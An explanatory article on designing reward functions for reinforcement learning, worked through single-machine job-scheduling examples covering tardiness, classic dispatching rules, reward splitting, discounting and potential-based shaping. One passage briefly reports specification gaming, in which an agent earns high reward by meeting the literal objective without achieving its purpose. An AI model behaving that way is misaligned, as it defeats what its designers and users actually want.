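# Specifying one task with several reward functions in reinforcement learning

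## Tasks, reward functions and policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. People write the formula that computes the reward, called the reward function, and for most tasks they could reasonably write it in more than one way.

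In a workshop with one machine that does one job at a time, someone has to pick the next job from the queue whenever the machine is free. One manager might want every job ready by its due date, another might care more about how long customers wait, and a third might want the jobs of a few important customers to go first. If each manager trained an agent to make the same choices for the same machine and jobs, only the reward function would have to differ, and that difference alone could lead the agents to serve the queue in different orders.

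### The vocabulary of scheduling

Each job has a processing time p, which is how long the machine needs for it, a due date d, which is when the customer should have it, and a priority v, which measures how much it matters relative to the other jobs. The order of the jobs then determines each job's completion time C, which is when the machine finishes it, and its waiting time, which is how long it waits in the queue before the machine starts on it.

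A job's tardiness is T = max(0, C − d), where C is its completion time and d is its due date. A job that finishes three hours late has a tardiness of 3, but one that finishes three hours early has a tardiness of 0, not −3, so finishing one job early cannot offset finishing another late. The makespan, Cₘₐₓ, is the completion time of the last job to finish.

Suppose three jobs are waiting when the workshop opens, and the machine takes job 2, then job 3, then job 1. All times are in hours from opening.

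| Job, in order served | p | d | v | Waiting time | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Job 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Job 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 5 |

Total waiting time is 8 hours, total tardiness is 5 hours and the makespan is 11 hours. The makespan would be 11 hours in any order, because a single machine that is never idle takes the same total time to do the same jobs. It can vary when there are several machines, or when the order affects how much time the machine loses between jobs. *Learning-Based Approaches for Job Shop Scheduling Problems* (Rihane, Dabah and AitZai, 2025) treats makespan as the classical objective of the job shop, a larger problem in which every job has to pass through a sequence of machines.

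### The workshop as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually model a task of this kind as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of decisions that affect later situations as well as the immediate reward. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a version with states, actions, transitions, a reward function, a discount factor and a probability distribution over starting states.

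In the workshop, a state consists of the time on the clock and the jobs in the queue, with their processing times, due dates and priorities. A state is Markov if it contains everything about the past that still affects the future. Suppose the machine needs half an hour of setup time whenever it switches from steel to aluminium. The state must then also include the material the machine worked on last, but not the rest of the morning's work.

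The actions in a state are the jobs the agent could start next. There are three at opening time, then two, then one. (Some schedulers also have the option of leaving the machine idle, which makes sense if an important job is about to arrive.)

Transitions give the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. In the small example, they are deterministic. If the machine starts job 2 at opening time, the next decision always comes at hour 2 with jobs 1 and 3 in the queue. Real workshops are less predictable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling with Random Job Arrivals* (2026) covers a shop where new jobs arrive at random while the agent tries to keep the makespan short.

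The reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return combines those numbers over a run:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum of rewards, which suits a queue that eventually empties. If jobs keep arriving forever, that sum can grow without limit, and a γ below 1 keeps the return finite. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 5 on the third decision counts as only 4.05, so the agent gains a little by delaying penalties.

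A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Formally, it gives a probability to every available action, although many policies simply name one. Workshops used policies written by hand, such as the dispatching rule "earliest due date first", long before they had learning agents. A policy covers more than a schedule, which is a list for one known set of jobs, because a policy must also handle queues that nobody has seen yet. A policy is optimal for a particular reward function and discount factor if no other policy has a higher expected return, meaning the return averaged over any randomness.

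To write the managers' reward functions for the run in the table, we assume that the agent receives its reward each time the machine finishes a job and that γ = 1.

- For due dates, the reward is minus the tardiness of that job. The rewards are 0, 0 and −5, and the return is −5.
- For short waits, it is minus the job's waiting time. The rewards are 0, −2 and −6, and the return is −8.
- For priority jobs, it is minus the priority times the completion time. The rewards are −4, −36 and −11, and the return is −51.

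The run has not changed. The manager with −51 did not have a worse day than the manager with −5, because returns from different reward functions are on different scales. A return is useful for comparing policies under one reward function. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox says that a reward function, together with the discounting, ranks all possible policies by expected return, and that any change to the reward function may change the ranking. This is true before any learning takes place.

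Under Liu, Wang and colleagues' definitions, the policy an agent learns depends on the reward function, the environment and the training algorithm. Their claim that the choice of reward function entirely determines the learned behaviour is therefore a bit too strong. A safer claim is that if the environment and the algorithm stay the same, a systematic difference between two agents must come from their reward functions.

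### Learning by trial

To learn a policy, the agent works through the queue repeatedly, usually in a simulation of the workshop. Its early choices are close to random. Each run leaves a record of states, actions and rewards, which the agent uses to estimate how much return tends to follow each choice. If leaving job 1 until last keeps leading to a penalty of 5, the estimate for that choice falls and the agent makes it less often. The agent still occasionally tries actions that look worse, because otherwise it would never discover that an estimate was wrong. Real queues vary too much to list every case, so a neural network often supplies the estimates, which lets the agent apply what it learned from one queue to similar ones. The manager's reasons do not affect what the agent learns. If the reward function leaves out due dates, the agent receives no penalty for a late job, and more training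 will not teach it to avoid lateness.

Learned schedulers go back at least to *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Job-shop Scheduling* (Zhang and Dietterich, 1995), which trained one on the preparation of space shuttle payloads for NASA and beat the best method then known for the task. *A Neural Reinforcement Learning Approach to Learn Local Dispatching Policies* (Riedmiller and Riedmiller, 1999) presented an agent that made local dispatching decisions to serve a plant-wide goal. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,408 candidate works on machine learning in scheduling and found several kinds of system in operation, but no evidence that would support a fair overall ranking of learning against conventional optimisation.

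### Wishes, task metrics and reward functions

Zhang and Dietterich's agent produced schedules for NASA, which wanted them to be short. The agent began with a schedule that overbooked staff and equipment, and repaired it one change at a time. It received a small penalty for each repair that left a conflict anywhere in the schedule. When no conflicts remained, it received a final reward of minus the schedule's "resource dilation factor", which is the makespan (the length of the finished schedule) times the number of resource types, divided by an index of how long and how overbooked the starting schedule was. The obvious reward would have been minus the makespan alone.

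Zhang and Dietterich included the division because a hard problem needs a long schedule however well the agent does, and they expected learning to be easier if the reward did not depend on the problem's difficulty. The small penalties encouraged the agent to find a good schedule in few steps, which concerns the search rather than the quality of the schedule. The reward function therefore differed from the measure of success for sensible reasons.

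What people want, the task metric they use to judge the finished work, and the reward function the agent trains on are three different things. The owner of the workshop may want customers to come back, but at the end of the month looks at the share of jobs that were on time. The agent trains on minus total tardiness. The metric is a reasonable stand-in for what the owner wants, and the reward function is a reasonable stand-in for the metric.

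Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe a procedure for turning a task's objectives into a reward function. The designer lists the objectives and repeatedly asks why each one matters until reaching objectives that matter in themselves. The designer then looks for a measurable quantity that captures each of these. In their route-planning example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both serve to save time, which trip duration in seconds measures well. Avoiding collisions is harder to measure. They suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but a car can brake hard without hitting anything. Finally, the designer selects a subset of the quantities as terms of the reward function, because some are redundant and others take too many resources to measure.

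Designers can also monitor measures that they leave out of the reward function. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes documentation in which designers list the metrics in the reward signal, any others they use to tune the system, and those they use only for oversight, such as differences in performance between demographic groups. The workshop owner might check whether small customers wait longer than large ones, while leaving the difference out of the agent's reward.

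In *MLREF*, Liu and colleagues formalize the relation between metric and reward as the reward design problem, a formulation they take from earlier work. A fitness function F scores a finished policy, as a task metric does. Training on a reward function R produces a policy π_R, and the designer searches for the R that maximizes F(π_R). R does not have to resemble F, so the designer can choose a reward function because it is easy to learn from, provided that the resulting policy does well on the metric.

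### The specification problem

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) use "specification" to mean conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want from it. They distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the formula the designer gives the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does). For example, if the designer wants a robot to move a mug promptly without breaking anything, the formula might reward distance from other objects and penalise slowness and wrong placement. Rudner and Toner don't treat the task metric as a separate category, but it should be one, because people can choose a bad metric as easily as a bad reward.

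The specification problem, then, is that these things can come apart at every join. In the workshop:

- The wish and the metric differ because the share of jobs on time treats a job that is an hour late and a job that is a month late alike. A workshop could report 95% and have given up on the other 5%.
- The metric and the reward function differ because one counts late jobs and the other counts late hours. Two jobs that are each an hour late give a return of −2, and a single job that is five hours late gives −5. The reward function ranks the schedule with two late jobs higher, while the metric ranks it lower.
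- The reward function and the behaviour differ whenever training stops short of an optimal policy.

An agent's failure to learn a task is easy to mistake for a badly written reward function. Comparing the return with the metric can help distinguish them. If the return is high and the metric is poor, the problem is probably the reward function. If both are low, the agent may not have learned the task. An agent can also get a high return by satisfying the literal objective without achieving its purpose, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call specification gaming.

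Knox's slides give a stricter test of whether a reward function matches what a person wants. It should rank both outcomes and gambles between outcomes as the person does. Suppose a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a drive that ends in a crash −50. The ranking looks right, but a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. That is better than the return for staying parked, yet hardly anybody would take that risk, so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. The sizes also matter in a workshop with uncertain processing times, where the agent has to weigh the risk of disappointing an important customer against the certainty of delaying somebody else.

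*Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward function misspecified when the policy the agent finds for it fails to meet the user's expectations. The paper traces some of these failures to the user's beliefs about the environment, so calculating the rewards more carefully will not always help. In one of its examples, a person is confused about what certain buttons do, and no reward function would both lead the agent to the outcome this person wants and seem correct to them. Similarly, a workshop owner might believe that switching materials takes no time. A reward function that penalises switching might be what gets the jobs out on time, but the owner would probably remove the penalty, thinking it was a mistake.

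## How the best schedule depends on the objective

The effect of the objective alone is easiest to see without learning, in a problem small enough to solve exactly. Suppose four jobs are waiting when the workshop opens. The workshop has one machine, which needs no setup time between jobs, and nobody interrupts a job once it has started. Job C comes from an important customer.

| Job | Processing time p | Due date d | Priority v |
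|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The four jobs can run in 24 orders, all with a makespan of 16 hours, so makespan gives no reason to prefer one order to another. Leaving the machine idle between jobs would not help with any objective below, because none improves when a job finishes later. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) calls such objectives monotonic. An objective that also penalised early jobs would not be monotonic. Job A would count as ten hours early if it finished at hour 2, so delaying it might be worthwhile.

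### Five objectives and five orders

Each row of this table shows an order that is best for one objective, and the columns give its score on all five. Lower scores are better. Scoring a schedule or policy on objectives other than the one that produced it is called cross-evaluation.

| Order | Best for | Total completion time | Priority-weighted completion time | Largest tardiness | Late jobs | Total tardiness |
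|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D | Total completion time | **33** | 123 | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| C A B D | Priority-weighted completion time | 38 | **83** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| D B C A | Largest tardiness | 45 | 171 | **5** | 3 | 10 |
| B C A D | Late jobs | 37 | 109 | 10 | **1** | 10 |
| D B A C | Total tardiness | 42 | 186 | 7 | 2 | **8** |

In the last row, D finishes at hour 6, B at 9, A at 11 and C at 16, which add up to 42. Weighting each finish time by its job's priority gives a total of 6 + 9 + 11 + 160 = 186. B is one hour late and C is seven hours late.

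Job D is either first or last in every row. It takes six hours and is due at hour 6, so it can only be on time if it starts immediately. B then finishes at hour 9 at the earliest, which is an hour late. This happens in D B C A and D B A C. In the other three orders, D runs last and finishes ten hours late.

Job C finishes on time in C A B D (hour 5) and B C A D (hour 8). It is one hour late in A B C D, five hours late in D B C A and seven hours late in D B A C. That last order has the least total tardiness but makes the most important customer wait longest, because total tardiness ignores priority. It also has the worst priority-weighted completion time of all 24 orders.

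The schedules B C A D and D B C A both have a total tardiness of 10 hours. Job D accounts for all ten hours in B C A D, while in D B C A three customers wait one, five and four hours past their due dates. A manager could reasonably prefer either schedule, but total tardiness alone does not distinguish between them.

Two of the rows could have been different, because two objectives have ties. B D C A ties with D B C A, with a largest tardiness of 5. C B A D ties with B C A D, with one late job each, but its priority-weighted completion time is 84, against 109 for B C A D. Someone who asked only for the fewest late jobs could get either C B A D or B C A D, and would have to look at another column to see how well the important customer fared.

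### One objective under two names

Total waiting time has no column because it would rank the orders exactly as total completion time does. A job's waiting time is its completion time minus its processing time. Adding this up over the four jobs gives

total waiting time = total completion time − 16,

since the processing times add up to 16 hours in any order. In A B C D the waits are 0, 2, 5 and 10 hours, which makes 17, or 33 − 16. The same thing happens with priorities. Priority-weighted waiting time is priority-weighted completion time minus 61, the sum of each priority times its processing time.

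The two objectives have the same best order but give different percentage gaps between schedules. C A B D is about 15% worse than A B C D on total completion time (38 against 33), but about 29% worse on total waiting time (22 against 17). Whether a scheduler comes within a given percentage of the best therefore depends on which total is used.

Total lateness is a less obvious case. A job's lateness is L = C − d, without the rule that early jobs count as zero, so it is negative for a job that finishes early. The due dates add up to 35, so total lateness is total completion time minus 35. As Lenstra and Shmoys point out, the due dates therefore don't affect which order is best. A manager who asked for low total lateness, hoping to meet due dates, would get A B C D, with a score of −2. In that order job D finishes ten hours late, but this is cancelled out in the total because job A finishes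 ten hours early.

### Shortest first, and Smith's rule

Shortest job first minimizes total completion time. If job i is directly in front of job j and we swap them, the pair still occupies the machine for the same stretch of time, so no other job moves. Job j finishes pᵢ hours earlier and job i finishes pⱼ hours later, so the total falls by pᵢ − pⱼ. An order with a longer job directly in front of a shorter one therefore cannot be the best. If no two jobs are equally long, shortest first is the only order without such a pair.

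This is an exchange argument, and it also gives a way to improve a bad schedule one step at a time. Starting from D B C A:

| Swap | New order | Total completion time |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | D B C A | 45 |
| D and B | B D C A | 42 |
| D and C | B C D A | 41 |
| D and A | B C A D | 37 |
| C and A | B A C D | 34 |
| B and A | A B C D | 33 |

All four customers wait for the first job, so its processing time counts four times in the total. The second job's time counts three times, and so on. For the order A B C D, the total is 4 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 5 + 6 = 33. The total is smallest when longer jobs have smaller multipliers.

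According to Lenstra and Shmoys, nobody knows who first used shortest first. *Various optimizers for single‐stage production* (Smith, 1956) introduced the version with priorities, which sorts jobs by priority divided by processing time, largest first. Putting job i before job j delays j by pᵢ hours, which is a delay of vⱼpᵢ when weighted by j's priority. Putting j before i gives a weighted delay of vᵢpⱼ. Job i should therefore go first if vⱼpᵢ is smaller than vᵢpⱼ, or equivalently if vᵢ/pᵢ is larger than vⱼ/pⱼ. If all the priorities are equal, Smith's rule becomes shortest first.

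The ratios are 2 for C, 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for D, so the order is C A B D. Putting B before C delays C by three hours and adds 30 to the total, while putting C before B delays B by five hours and adds 5. The difference of 25 is the gap between B C A D (109) and C B A D (84).

The manager gave job C a priority of 10, but any priority above 2.5 would produce the same schedule, because C goes first whenever its ratio exceeds A's. With a priority of 2, the order would be A C B D. Changing an objective's numbers can therefore have no effect over a wide range and then suddenly move a job up the queue.

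### Earliest due date first

Sorting by due date, which gives D B C A, minimises the largest tardiness. Jackson proved in 1955 that this rule minimises the largest lateness, and any order that does so also minimises the largest tardiness.

The proof is another exchange argument. Suppose job i is directly before job j, although j is due sooner. Swapping them makes j finish earlier, so j is less late. Job i now finishes when j used to finish, but i is due later than j, so i is less late than j was. The larger lateness of the pair has therefore gone down, and no other job has moved. Repeated swaps turn any order into the due-date order without raising the largest lateness.

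In the order A B C D, for instance, job D is ten hours late. Swapping C and D makes D five hours late and C seven hours late, so the largest tardiness drops from ten hours to seven.

The due-date rule doesn't use processing times. Lenstra and Shmoys illustrate this with Bob Cratchit, the clerk in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who has a full in-basket and no idea how long each job will take. He can still put the jobs in the best order for finishing everything on time. If the due-date order misses a due date, every other order misses one too. The due-date order of the four jobs does miss one, so no order finishes them all on time.

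Sorting by due date gives the smallest possible maximum lateness, but other orders can achieve it too, as *1.3 Due Dates*, a web page on single-machine scheduling, points out. The order B D C A puts B before D and makes D three hours late, but the maximum is still C's five hours. The page also describes Smith's procedure for finding the tied schedule with the lowest total completion time. It fills the schedule from the back, each time placing the longest job that can go there without exceeding the maximum. Only A can finish at hour 16 without being more than five hours late, and of the remaining jobs only C can finish at hour 14. Either B or D can finish at hour 9, so the longer job, D, goes there. The result is B D C A, with a total completion time of 42 instead of 45.

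Learned schedulers are still commonly compared with the earliest-due-date rule. For example, *Online Single-Machine Scheduling via Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Fadda and colleagues, 2022) compares four learning algorithms with it.

### Counting late jobs

Sorting by due date does badly on the number of late jobs, because only D, which goes first, finishes on time. The Moore-Hodgson procedure also considers the jobs in due-date order, but whenever the job it has just added would finish late, it removes the longest job added so far, which may be that same job.

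1. D would finish at hour 6 and is due at 6. Keep it.
2. B would finish at hour 9 and is due at 8. Remove the longer of D and B, which is D. B now finishes at hour 3.
3. C would finish at hour 8 and is due at 9. Keep it.
4. A would finish at hour 10 and is due at 12. Keep it.

The jobs that remain go in due-date order and the removed ones go at the end, which gives B C A D.

The procedure works because every late job counts equally, so if one job has to be late, it should be the one that frees the most time for the others. After each step, the schedule holds as many on-time jobs as possible from those considered so far. It also uses the least machine time of any on-time selection of that size, which leaves as much time as possible for the next job.

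Moore published the procedure in a supplement to *An n Job, One Machine Sequencing Algorithm* (1968) and credited it to Hodgson. In *Moore's Greedy Algorithm for Minimizing the Number of Late Jobs*, Menezes and Plaxton (2026) note that Moore gave no separate proof of it and that others supplied one later. They study the other method in Moore's paper, which considers jobs from shortest to longest and accepts each one if all the accepted jobs can still be on time. Jackson's rule is used to check whether they can. On the four jobs, this method accepts A, B and C and rejects D, the same selection as Hodgson's procedure.

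Like the share of jobs on time, this count gives no reason to hurry a job that is already late. Also limiting the largest tardiness would give a reason, but *Minimizing the Number of Tardy Jobs and Maximal Tardiness* (2024) proves that the combined problem is NP-hard, although each problem is easy on its own.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. An algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

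Adding priorities to the count is enough to make it NP-hard as well. Lenstra and Shmoys' book has an example with planes that are running out of fuel while they wait to land. Minimising the number of planes that crash is easy, whereas minimising the number of passengers who die is NP-hard. When all the due dates are the same, choosing which jobs to finish on time is equivalent to the knapsack problem, in which somebody has to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited size. (The Moore-Hodgson procedure still works if shorter jobs never have lower priorities than longer ones, but job C is longer than A and B and matters more.)

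### Total tardiness has no simple rule

Total tardiness looks like a small variation on total completion time, but the exchange argument breaks down. Consider jobs A and C, one directly after the other:

| The pair starts at | Tardiness with A first | Tardiness with C first |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 3 (after B) | 1 | 0 |
| Hour 9 (after D and B) | 7 | 9 |

The better order for jobs A and C depends on what the machine has done before. At hour 3 there is still time to finish C by its due date, so C should go first. At hour 9 C will be late either way, but A can still finish on time if it goes first.

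With total completion time, the better order for two neighbouring jobs never depends on when they start. According to Lenstra and Shmoys, sorting works when there is a preference order, which is a ranking of the jobs in which swapping two neighbours into their ranked order never makes the schedule worse, whatever comes before or after them. Jobs A and C show that total tardiness has no such ranking, because A would have to rank above C given what happens at hour 9 and below C given what happens at hour 3.

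That rules out one method of proof, but a fast algorithm could still exist. The question stayed open for more than a decade, until Du and Leung proved in *Minimizing Total Tardiness on One Machine is NP-Hard* (1990) that the problem is NP-hard in the ordinary sense, which is weaker than strong NP-hardness. Lawler had already found an algorithm whose running time depends on the size of the processing times as well as the number of jobs, and it can be practical if the times are small whole numbers.

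With four jobs, it is easy to check all 24 orders and find that only D B A C has a total tardiness of 8. Twenty jobs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which is too many to check, so people use rules that usually give good schedules, such as the modified due date rule that Baker and Bertrand proposed in 1982. Whenever the machine is free, at time t, the rule picks the job with the smallest value of max(d, t + p), the later of its due date and the earliest time it could finish.

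On the four jobs, the values at hour 0 are 12 for A, 8 for B, 9 for C and 6 for D, so D goes first. At hour 6 the values are 12 for A, 9 for B and 11 for C, so B goes next. At hour 9, A's value is still 12, but C can no longer finish before hour 14, so A goes before C. The resulting order, D B A C, is the best one, although the rule does not guarantee the best order in general. It works here because it uses the current time, which neither shortest first nor earliest due date does.

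Exact methods have also improved a lot. Çetinkaya, Büyüktahtakın and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs*, report that a method from 2021 solves problems with up to 1,200 jobs. They searched for better rules by having a language model repeatedly rewrite an existing rule as computer code, while a separate program scored each version. Starting from shortest first produced no good rules. Starting from earliest due date produced a rule that improved on it, and starting from modified due date produced one that beat the established rules they tested, on problems with up to 500 jobs.

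Minimizing total tardiness can concentrate the delay on one job. In the schedule D B A C, job C waits eleven hours, the longest it could wait, and accounts for seven of the eight hours of tardiness. This contradicts Çetinkaya and colleagues, who also recommend total tardiness as an objective because, they argue, it keeps any job from waiting too long.

Largest lateness and total lateness are the two ends of one family of objectives. Arancibia-Castillo and Soto (2026), in *The k-Sum Lateness Problem on a Single Machine*, study the sum of the k largest latenesses in a schedule. When k = 1, this is the largest lateness, and it is best to schedule jobs in order of due date. When k equals the number of jobs, it is total lateness, and it is best to schedule the shortest jobs first. They show that for values of k in between, no fixed rule for sorting jobs by processing time and due date, including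 any blend of these two, is always best.

On the four jobs, each value of k has a different best order:

| k | Best order | Sum of the k largest latenesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D B C A (tied with B D C A) | 5 |
| 2 | D B A C | 8 |
| 3 | B A C D | 6 |
| 4 | A B C D | −2 |

Counting the three worst latenesses (k = 3) instead of the two worst (k = 2) is enough to move job D from first place to last.

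## Turning an objective into step-by-step rewards

The objectives in the last section all score a finished schedule, while an agent receives rewards during the run. The simplest way to connect the two is to give a reward of 0 after every decision except the last, and minus the objective after the last. If the objective is total completion time and the agent serves the four jobs in the order A B C D, it receives 0, 0, 0 and −33. This reward is called sparse because it is rarely nonzero, and sparse rewards often come only at the end, while a dense reward is nonzero after most decisions.

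With γ = 1, the sparse reward ranks all 24 orders correctly. It is hard to learn from because one number has to account for every decision in the run. Suppose A and B are finished, it is hour 5, and the agent has to choose between C and D. The final total depends on that choice, but also on whether A or B went first:

| Served so far | Total if C is next | Total if D is next |
|---|---|---|
| A B | 33 | 34 |
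| B A | 34 | 35 |

A total of 34 can follow either choice, and the state at hour 5 does not show which job went first. The agent has to average over many runs to learn that C is better. If it saw only the costs that arise after hour 5, it would find 16 for C and 17 for D every time.

Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as runs get longer. In *Scalability and Performance Trade-offs Between Q-Learning and Parallel Intensified Simulated Annealing*, Burdett and Corry (2026) study the flexible job shop, where each step of a job, called an operation, can often run on any of several machines. Their largest problems have 387 operations, so a sparse reward would give the agent one number for all 387 assignments. They add that sparse rewards hinder exploration, since the agent gets little sign of which untried choices are promising.

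### Three ways to split an objective

**Total completion time.** Each hour counts towards this total once for every job that is still unfinished. After each decision, the agent can therefore receive minus the number of unfinished jobs times the elapsed time:

| Job on the machine | Hours | Unfinished jobs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | −8 |
| B | 3 | 3 | −9 |
| C | 5 | 2 | −10 |
| D | 6 | 1 | −6 |

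The rewards add up to −33. If we add up the priorities of the unfinished jobs instead of counting the jobs, we get 13 × 2 + 12 × 3 + 11 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 123, the priority-weighted completion time. If we count the unfinished jobs but leave out the one on the machine, we get 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 17, the total waiting time.

The same method works when jobs arrive during the run. In *Automated decision-making for dynamic task assignment at scale*, Lo Bianco, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2025) apply it to offices where employees process cases such as loan applications. A case's cycle time runs from its arrival to its completion, or to the end of the run if the case is still open then. On a plot of the number of open cases against time, each reward is minus the area under one stretch of the curve, and the total area is the sum of the cycle times. Lo Bianco and colleagues prove that, with γ = 1,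 the return is minus the number of cases times their average cycle time.

**Makespan.** On one machine, the order of the jobs doesn't change the makespan, so this example uses two. Suppose jobs X and Y both go through a saw and then a sander. X needs 2 hours on the saw and 8 on the sander, while Y needs 3 and 1. If neither job had to wait for a machine, X would finish at hour 10 and Y at hour 4, so 10 hours is a lower bound on the makespan. After each assignment, the scheduler recalculates the bound using the actual finishing times so far, and the agent's reward is minus the increase in the bound.

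| Assignment | Hours | Lower bound | Reward | Latest finish so far | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X first** | | 10 | | 0 | |
| X on saw | 0–2 | 10 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Y on saw | 2–5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | −3 |
| X on sander | 2–10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| Y on sander | 10–11 | 11 | −1 | 11 | −1 |
| **Y first** | | 10 | | 0 | |
| Y on saw | 0–3 | 10 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| X on saw | 3–5 | 13 | −3 | 5 | −2 |
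| Y on sander | 3–4 | 13 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| X on sander | 5–13 | 13 | 0 | 13 | −8 |

Once every operation is scheduled, the bound equals the makespan, so the rewards add up to 10 minus the makespan. The total is −1 with X first and −3 with Y first. The 10 depends only on the jobs, so it doesn't affect which schedule is best.

The last two columns show another split, which uses the latest finishing time in the schedule so far. These rewards add up to minus the makespan itself, −11 or −13. Under both splits, sawing X first is better by two hours. Sawing Y first delays X, and the penalty for this comes on the next assignment with the lower bound but mostly at the end with the latest finish.

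**Total tardiness.** The agent can receive −1 for each hour that each unfinished job is overdue, as that hour passes. In the order D B A C, the reward is 0 while D is on the machine, −1 during B, −2 during A and −5 during C, which adds up to −8. These penalties arise because B finishes an hour late and C is overdue from hour 9 onwards.

This reward can still be quite sparse, since it stays at zero until the first due date passes. *A Sliding-Window-Based Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Assembly Flow Shop Scheduling* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case from home appliance manufacturing. Each order contains several products and counts as finished only when the last one is ready, so most assignments don't immediately change tardiness.

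All three splits use a running measure M that equals the objective when the run ends, and each reward is minus the latest increase in M. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate values of M cancel, leaving the starting value, which the agent can't influence, minus the final value.

### Small changes that alter the objective

A programmer might give the agent minus the number of waiting jobs once per decision and forget to multiply by the elapsed time. On the four jobs, three are waiting after the first choice, then two, one and none. The return is −(3 + 2 + 1 + 0) = −6 for every order, so the agent has no reason to prefer one order to another. With the elapsed time included, A B C D costs 17 and D C B A costs 31. (The same question arises with traffic signals, whose phases vary in length.)

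Burdett and Corry list a reward that is easy to confuse with the latest-finish split. After every assignment, it gives minus the latest finishing time instead of minus the increase in that time. On one machine, the order A B C D then gets −(2 + 5 + 10 + 16) = −33, which is minus the total completion time. The agent therefore learns to serve the shortest job first, even though the reward was meant for makespan. With the saw and the sander, in the sequence of assignments shown above, putting X first gives −(2 + 5 + 10 + 11) = −28 and putting Y first gives −(3 + 5 + 5 + 13) = −26, so the schedule with the longer makespan has the higher return.

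Burdett and Corry call both rewards myopic because they only reflect immediate outcomes. For the reward based on makespan increases, this depends on the discount factor. An agent with γ = 0 would be myopic, but with γ = 1 the increases add up to the full makespan, so maximising the return minimises the makespan.

Extra reward terms can also change what the agent optimizes. Qiu and colleagues also charge their agent a small penalty δ for each unit of time between decisions. In absolute value, the total reward is therefore total tardiness plus δ times the length of the run, although they state that it equals total tardiness. With their chosen value, δ = 0.3, the agent gains by accepting one more hour of tardiness if this shortens the run by more than 3⅓ hours. The effect seems to have been small in practice, as average tardiness showed no trend across δ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, at 4,234, 4,164,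 4,279 and 4,180 respectively.

Discounting can do more harm. Suppose the agent pays for tardiness only when it finishes a job, and γ applies to each hour. Seen from the due date, finishing a job L hours late costs

L × γᴸ.

The first factor grows with the delay and the second shrinks, so their product is largest at L = −1/ln γ, or about 19.5 hours for γ = 0.95. Beyond that point, each hour of delay makes the penalty smaller. The penalty is 7.2 for a job that is 20 hours late, 5.1 for one that is 40 hours late, and 2.8 for one that is 60 hours late. An agent with this reward therefore has a reason to leave its most overdue jobs until the end.

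Penalizing tardiness as it accrues removes this incentive. The discounted penalty is (1 − γᴸ)/(−ln γ), which is 12.5 for 20 hours and 18.6 for 60 hours. It never exceeds 19.5, but it always rises with the delay. Without discounting (γ = 1), both versions give the same return, so a designer who checked the arithmetic that way would not notice the difference.

A γ closer to 1 pushes the turning point further away, to about 99.5 hours for γ = 0.99. Many schedulers discount per decision instead of per hour, so their turning point depends on how many decisions the agent makes while the job is late. Qiu and colleagues tried four discount factors, and average tardiness varied by about 4%, from 4,121 at γ = 0.97 to 4,312 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it was 4,191.

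### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which extra rewards are safe for any task. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, which assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

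F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

An optimal policy for the new reward is then also optimal for the old one. To see why, add up the extra rewards over three steps, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Everything in between cancels. If the run ends in a state with potential 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the run never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because the first term on the right goes to 0. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also shows that shaping lowers the return of a single run by the potential of its first state. The agent does not choose where it starts, so shaping shifts the returns of all policies by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

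The theorem also has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full. If an extra reward does not have this form, then for some combination of transitions and original rewards, no optimal policy under the new reward is optimal under the old one. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* limits this claim to cases where one assumes nothing more about the task, so a bonus of another form is not necessarily harmful in a particular task.

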